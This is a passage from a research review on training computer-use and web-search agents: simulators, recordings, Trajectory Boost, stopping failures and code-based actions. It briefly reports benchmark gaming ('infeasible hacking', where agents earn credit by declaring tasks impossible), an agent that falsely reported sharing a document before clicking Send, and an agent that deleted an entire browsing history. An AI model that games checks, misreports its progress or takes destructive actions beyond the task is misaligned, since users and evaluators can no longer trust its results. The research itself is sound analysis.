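Both agents learned to search less often, but only the one trained in simulation learned to read more pages. This is because the simulator's instructions required search snippets to "tease information without fully answering". An agent that relied on snippets would miss details, so successful attempts tended to be those in which it opened the pages. On the live web, snippets often contained enough to answer the training question. Opening a page then brought no extra reward, so the agent learned to skip it. Reading pages probably helps on WideSearch because a complete table needs more detail than snippets provide.

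This is a weaker test of the live web than the one by Yan and colleagues because the two agents can't have practised on the same questions. An agent can't answer a question about an invented smartphone by searching Google. The simulated questions may have been better practice for filling in tables, regardless of the search engine used with them.

The simulator also wasn't very realistic. In a separate test of how well models predict the responses of real environments, the Qwen Team's best model scored 37.8 out of 100 on search, compared with 68.5 on software engineering. The simulator seems to have helped because it made a useful habit necessary. An experiment with agents that use software tools is consistent with this. Plain simulation lowered their score on the Tool Decathlon test from 32.4 to 31.5, while simulation with deliberate obstacles, such as errors and incomplete results, raised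 it to 36.1.

### Learning from recordings

*OffSeeker* (2026) removes searching from training altogether. Its model starts with supervised fine-tuning, as PC Agent does, and then goes through direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of better and worse responses to make the better ones more likely. The model never makes its own attempts during training, so there are no search fees, but somebody still has to produce the recordings it trains on.

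In tests with live search, OffSeeker matched agents with up to 30 billion parameters that had trained by online reinforcement learning. It scored 13.8 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult expert questions, at least as high as two such agents, WebExplorer-8B and ASearcher-Web-QwQ. Because these tests again compare whole systems, they can't show that training on recordings works better than live practice, but they show that an agent can become competitive on the live web without practising there.

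### Training offline and searching online

Research agents don't have to train on the live web, since agents trained on local corpora, simulators and recordings have learned to search it. Live training may still help. In the closest comparison, it was ahead by 1.88 points, but a lead that small could be partly chance. The Qwen Team's result favours simulation, but it reflects the design of the simulated tasks as well as the search engine.

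An agent trained locally can still do better with live web results when it is in use. Yan and colleagues took 246 questions for which their locally trained agent had searched for text. They kept its queries the same and changed only the source of the results. Although the agent had never used Google's text search in training, it answered 64.1% of the questions correctly with Google's results and 56.1% with results from the local Wikipedia copy, a difference of about 20 questions.

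A larger stored collection may close much of that gap for questions whose answers don't change. *DeepResearchGym* (Ning, Coelho and colleagues, 2025) tested report-writing systems on 1,000 questions, first with their usual commercial search services and then with an archive of about 87 million English web pages from 2022. One system, GPT-Researcher, covered 60.6% of the key points with commercial search and 64.7% with the archive. The archive had an advantage because it contained the pages that the key points came from. It also returns the same results every time, so other researchers can repeat the test, which is difficult on a web that keeps changing.

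Wherever an agent trained, developers need live tests to check whether it can find this morning's news or cope with a site that blocks it, because they can't test either with an archive from 2022. Live training might also matter most in these situations, but the existing comparisons don't isolate them. DeepResearcher's training left out time-sensitive questions. Yan and colleagues included a test set about recent news, LiveVQA, but for their two copies they report only the average over all five sets, which could hide a benefit on recent events.

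## PC Agent-E and longer tasks, May 2025 to late 2026

PC Agent-E returned to learning from recordings in May 2025, a month after DeepResearcher. It kept the first PC Agent's recorder and still used a language model to write the missing thoughts, but it got far more training examples from each recording. GAIR also ran some of the comparisons it had left out the first time.

### Nine more proposals for every screen

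Two people recorded 312 tasks on their own Windows computers in a single day, taking about three minutes per task. More than two-thirds of the recordings had at most ten steps and none had more than 30, so they were tasks rather than work under the distinction the first PC Agent paper drew.

For PC Agent-E, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then one of the leading computer-use models, wrote a thought for each recorded action. Unlike GPT-4o in the earlier work, it was not shown the person's later actions, so its thoughts rely less on hindsight.

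The next stage, Trajectory Boost, generates more training examples from each recorded step. Claude receives the task, the person's steps so far and the screenshot, and proposes a next action with its reasoning. It does this nine times per screenshot, because there is often more than one good way to continue. With the person's own action, each step yields ten examples, and the total of 27,000 implies about 2,700 recorded steps. Nobody carries out Claude's proposals, so a bad one can enter the training data unnoticed.

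He and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an open model from Alibaba, on these examples. This model replaced both the planner and the separate clicking model of the first PC Agent. Its input is the task, the current screenshot and a text log of its earlier thoughts and actions. It outputs a thought and an action, including the coordinates of any click.

### Where the improvement came from

GAIR tested the agent on WindowsAgentArena-V2, its corrected version of an existing benchmark. The new version has 141 tasks in 11 Windows applications, and for most of them a program checks whether the computer ended up in the right state. The original had serious bugs. For example, one task gave full marks to an agent that deleted the entire browsing history when it was supposed to clear only the YouTube history. The table shows success rates with a limit of 30 steps.

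| Model | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B, untrained | 14.9 |
| Trained on the human recordings, with thoughts | 17.2 |
| Trained on Claude's own attempts (distillation) | 26.2 |
| Trained on human recordings and Claude's attempts | 26.9 |
| PC Agent-E | 36.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 32.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking | 35.4 |

Even with thoughts added, the human recordings raised the score by only 2.3 points, or about three tasks. Claude's proposals added another 18.8 points. Most of the improvement therefore came from Claude's reasoning and choices, which fits poorly with the idea of human cognition transfer.

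He and colleagues also read 50 attempts in which PC Agent-E succeeded and the untrained model failed. The trained agent planned better and corrected itself more, but they saw no significant improvement in its knowledge of software or the accuracy of its clicks. Yet the first PC Agent paper had called practical knowledge of software the most important thing that agents lacked and people could teach. GAIR still hasn't reported training a model on the same recordings without the thoughts.

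The human recordings also seem to have helped, mainly by providing good situations to learn from. For the distillation comparison, Claude attempted each of the 312 tasks ten times, and the model trained on all 3,120 attempts. PC Agent-E learned from the same teacher and the same tasks but scored 9.8 points higher, probably because when Claude works alone, an early mistake takes it to screens that a competent person would never reach, and it has to continue from there. In Trajectory Boost, every proposal starts from a screen on a route that led to success. Simply mixing the human recordings with Claude's attempts added less than a point.

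That 9.8-point gap is uncertain because, with 141 tasks, its standard error is about 5.5 points if the two scores are independent. However, Trajectory Boost also did better at most of the smaller data sizes that GAIR tried. The distillation data included Claude's failures, and discarding them before training might have narrowed the gap. Trajectory Boost was also much faster, taking about 3 hours to generate the data, compared with 900 for Claude's live attempts.

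PC Agent-E beat Claude, its teacher model, by only about five tasks, too few to show that it was the better agent. Both did very badly on the 42 of 141 tasks that use LibreOffice, a free office suite. PC Agent-E completed two of them and Claude one.

### Credit for giving up

PC Agent-E was trained only on Windows, but it also improved on OSWorld, which He and colleagues ran on Linux. Its overall score rose from 11.1% to 14.9%, the net result of one increase and one decrease.

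Thirty of OSWorld's 369 tasks are impossible, for example because they require a feature that no longer exists. An agent gets credit for such a task if it declares failure at any point. An agent that gave up on everything would therefore score 8.1%, not far below the untrained model's score. Of the untrained model's 41 successes, 26 were on impossible tasks. Training raised success on the possible tasks from 4.4% to 10.9% but lowered it on the impossible ones from 86.7% to 63.3%.

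He and colleagues called this flaw "infeasible hacking" and removed all impossible tasks from WindowsAgentArena-V2. That makes the scores easier to interpret, but the benchmark can't test whether an agent recognises a request it can't fulfil. They suggested that future tests could check the agent's reasons for declaring a task impossible.

### Failing to stop

Raising the step limit from 15 to 30 increased PC Agent-E's success rate from 26.9% to 36.0%, but at 50 steps the rate fell to 31.4%. The drop is surprising because more steps should help an agent, or at least do no harm.

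According to He and colleagues, the main cause was that the agent didn't recognise when it had finished a task, so it kept acting and often undid or disrupted the result. The 30-step limit had presumably ended some of these attempts before that could happen. Chance may account for part of the drop, which amounts to six or seven tasks.

He and colleagues blame the training data, because over 90% of the recordings were about 15 steps or shorter, so the model had few long examples to learn from. This can't be the whole explanation, because the original model, which wasn't trained on these recordings, also scored lower, falling from 14.9% to 11.9%. The fine-tuning may have failed to fix a weakness that was already there.

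They propose either adding longer recordings or training the agent to detect completion. A later experiment with agents that type commands in a terminal suggests that longer examples can cause other problems. In *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training*, Dang, Just and Jia (2026) trained the same small model, Qwen3-8B, on about 59,000 recordings of a stronger model's work. They cut the recordings off at four lengths, measured in tokens (the word fragments that language models process).

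Success rose as the training examples lengthened to 12,000 tokens and then levelled off, with 111 successful attempts at 12,000 tokens and 110 at 16,000. The model trained on the shortest examples tended to stop too early, while the one trained on the longest tended to carry on needlessly. On a web-scraping task, the latter often wrote a working script, noticed a minor formatting issue and broke the script while trying to fix it. But it also learned from those examples to recover from errors. On a task that required repairing a failed software build, it succeeded in seven of eight attempts, compared with three for the model trained on 12,000-token examples.

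He and colleagues associate short examples with stopping too late, while Dang and colleagues associate them with stopping too early. The two studies are not directly comparable, because GAIR recorded short tasks in full, whereas Dang and colleagues cut long recordings short and so removed many of the endings. Length alone evidently doesn't determine whether an agent learns to stop.

Dang and colleagues raised the number of successful attempts from 110 to 126 by training first on all examples up to 8,000 tokens and then on selected longer ones. Most of that improvement came from training in two stages, since using all the longer examples in the second stage gave 123.

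Newer agents still have trouble knowing when to stop. *Are We There Yet?* (2026), a study of agents that could operate desktop software for blind users, found stopping failures in 410 of 2,148 partly completed attempts. These included stopping too early and continuing needlessly. One agent created a new Excel sheet as requested, then kept adding more.

*CANDID* (2026) describes a check against stopping too early. The check samples several alternative next actions and lets the agent stop only if every sample marks the job as done. In one case, an agent reported that it had shared a document before it had clicked Send. Some of the sampled actions were to click Send, so the agent continued. Requiring unanimity makes it harder to stop, so the check could make matters worse for an agent like PC Agent-E.

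### How much can 78 examples teach?

PC Agent-E's small training set fitted GAIR's broader claim that a few well-chosen examples are enough to make a model a good agent. The lab took this idea furthest with agents that write code and run commands instead of clicking.

In *LIMI* (2025), Xiao, Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned GLM-4.5, a large open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on only 78 examples. The examples were records of four doctoral students working with GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading model, on software and research tasks until each task succeeded. After fine-tuning, GLM-4.5's score on AgencyBench, GAIR's own set of ten long tasks, rose from 45.1% to 73.5%.

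That is a gain of 28.4 points over the untrained model. The paper puts more emphasis on a comparison with GLM-4.5 trained on 10,000 examples from another dataset, which scored 47.8%. But those 10,000 examples improved the model by less than 3 points, and two other datasets made it worse, so beating these datasets is not much evidence that 78 examples are enough.

AgencyBench also closely resembles the training data. Both use GAIR's command-line tool and cover the same kinds of work. The paper illustrates its queries with a five-part request to build the board game Gomoku, which closely matches one of the ten test tasks. PC Agent-E's developers removed recordings that were too similar to test tasks, but Xiao and colleagues mention no such check in their account of the dataset.

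The improvement was much smaller on outside benchmarks. Without the command-line tool, the average rose from 48.7% to 50.0%. Xiao and colleagues report 57.2% with the tool and conclude that the tool helps, but that average includes AgencyBench and the 50.0% doesn't. The seven outside scores alone average 45.6% with the tool, which is lower than the untrained model's 48.7% without it.

*daVinci-Agency* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, February 2026) is better evidence for the claim because it didn't rely on a stronger teacher. Jiang and colleagues built tasks from pull requests, which are proposed changes to a software project, by linking up to five that built on or repaired one another. GLM-4.6, the successor to GLM-4.5, worked through each chain with its own earlier changes still in place, and the researchers kept only attempts that came close to what the human programmers had done. They then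 trained GLM-4.6 itself on the resulting 239 examples, which averaged about 116 tool calls each. The table gives its average over six scores from outside benchmarks.

| Training data | Examples | Average score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 44.1 |
| SWE-Smith | 66,000 | 37.3 |
| CodeAgent | 59,939 | 28.1 |
| CC-Bench | 260 | 43.6 |
| GAIR, single changes | 2,786 | 31.5 |
| GAIR, changes chained by date | 600 | 42.5 |
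| GAIR, linked changes (daVinci-Agency) | 239 | 47.5 |

Training on daVinci-Agency raised GLM-4.6's score by 3.4 points. All three rival datasets lowered it, so comparing daVinci-Agency with them again makes the gain look larger. The paper's headline improvement of 148% is relative to SWE-Smith on Toolathlon, a test of tool use. The model scored 23.1% there after training on daVinci-Agency and 9.3% after training on SWE-Smith. It scored 15.7% before either, so the improvement over the original model is 47%.

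Among GAIR's own datasets, training on linked changes worked better than training on single changes or on changes that merely followed one another in time, and it took fewer examples. This supports the idea that models learn something from long, connected tasks that they don't learn from isolated ones, although the datasets also differed in size.

How much a few examples help depends heavily on the model. The same 239 examples raised Qwen3-32B's average by only 1.2 points and the much smaller Qwen3-4B's by 0.4. PC Agent-E's 27,000 examples likewise lifted a 7-billion-parameter model only from 5.0% to 6.4%, which He and colleagues attribute to the model's weak knowledge and inaccurate clicking. A smaller version of GLM-4.5 doubled its AgencyBench score after LIMI's training, from 17.0% to 34.3%, but still scored below the larger model without that training. The examples seem to draw out and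 organise abilities that a model already has, most of which came from earlier training by companies with far more data and computing power than the lab.

### More recordings

In *OpenCUA*, Wang, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025) collected 22,500 recorded tasks on Windows, macOS and Ubuntu, about 72 times as many as PC Agent-E used. They too had language models write the reasoning, with one model checking another's explanations. Performance kept improving as they added data. Their largest model reached 45.0% on OSWorld-Verified, a corrected version of OSWorld, while Qwen2.5-VL-72B, the model PC Agent-E was built on, scored at most 5.0%.

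Recordings with model-written thoughts can teach a model a great deal, so GAIR's human recordings may have produced a gain of only 2.3 points because there were too few of them (312). Trajectory Boost made up for the shortage by adding training data generated by Claude. Raising the step limit from 50 to 100 also did little for *OpenCUA*, whose largest model went from 44.9% to 45.0%.

The best general models soon far exceeded these scores. By June 2026, five leading models had scored between 78.7% and 85.4% on OSWorld-Verified, according to a table by R&D World (2026).

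Researchers have therefore moved to longer tasks. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) introduced a benchmark of complete workflows in which an agent must carry information between applications and keep track of changes until the final product is ready. The benchmark has 108 workflows, and each typically takes a person about 1.6 hours, according to *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026). By comparison, the people who recorded PC Agent-E's data took about three minutes per task.

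### From clicks to code

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and emphasized the model's ability to use a computer (Forlini, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, 2026). Its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, calls the model state-of-the-art on computer use.

*OpenGCUA* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on the 82 OSWorld 2.0 tasks that don't need the internet. When the model could use only the screen, mouse and keyboard, it earned 67.1% of the available credit, including partial credit, but fully completed only 36.6% of the tasks. When it could also write and run programs, it earned 75.7% of the credit, fully completed 46.3% of the tasks and needed only a third as many steps.

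All eight models in the study did better with code. To find out why, Zhou and colleagues gave three of them new abilities one at a time. First they added a shell, which lets an agent run text commands on files and programs. Then they let the agent combine clicks and commands in a single program. The table shows average credit, including partial credit.

| Model | Screen only | Screen and shell | Programs combining both |
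|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Max | 46.9 | 57.2 | 62.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 28.0 | 50.9 | 56.7 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 29.6 | 55.8 | 63.2 |

Most of the improvement came from the shell, which lets an agent change a file directly instead of clicking through menus. Programs added another 5 to 7 points because they can repeat an action, check the result and choose the next step without calling the model each time. In one task, GPT-6 Astra wrote a program that compared an email draft with a saved version and clicked Send only if they matched. In another, it changed the backgrounds of two slides and checked that the other 64 parts of the file were unchanged.

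Checks like these could help PC Agent-E, which has trouble recognising when a task is finished, at least where a program can test for completion. But the model still has to choose the right thing to check, and a matching draft doesn't prove that the email arrived.

Working on someone's own computer is harder for an agent than working in a benchmark because the owner may be using the mouse, windows move, logins expire, and several files may have similar names. Zhou and colleagues built a version of their system for these conditions. Unlike the first PC Agent, it can ask the user for help. GPT-6 Astra completed all four of their test tasks on a Mac, at an estimated cost of $18.29 per task, and Claude Opus 5 completed three. Four tasks are too few to give a reliable success rate.

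The move to code makes recordings of clicks less useful as examples of how to act. PC Tracker would record a person updating 29 customer records by clicking through them one by one. GPT-6 Astra did the same task with a 64-line program, so an agent trained to copy the person would learn the slower method. Zhou and colleagues point out that OpenAI's guide for developers now recommends short programs over individual clicks and keystrokes. GAIR is moving in the same direction with LIMI and daVinci-Agency, which use training data from command-line work.

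Agents still need clicks for software they can't control any other way, and recordings also show what people want done and what a finished job looks like. Trajectory Boost could use these recordings by asking a model to propose programs instead of clicks for each recorded screen. But one program can replace twenty clicks and leave the computer in a state the person never reached. The recording would then have no screen from which to propose the next step, so the agent would have to practise on a real or simulated computer.
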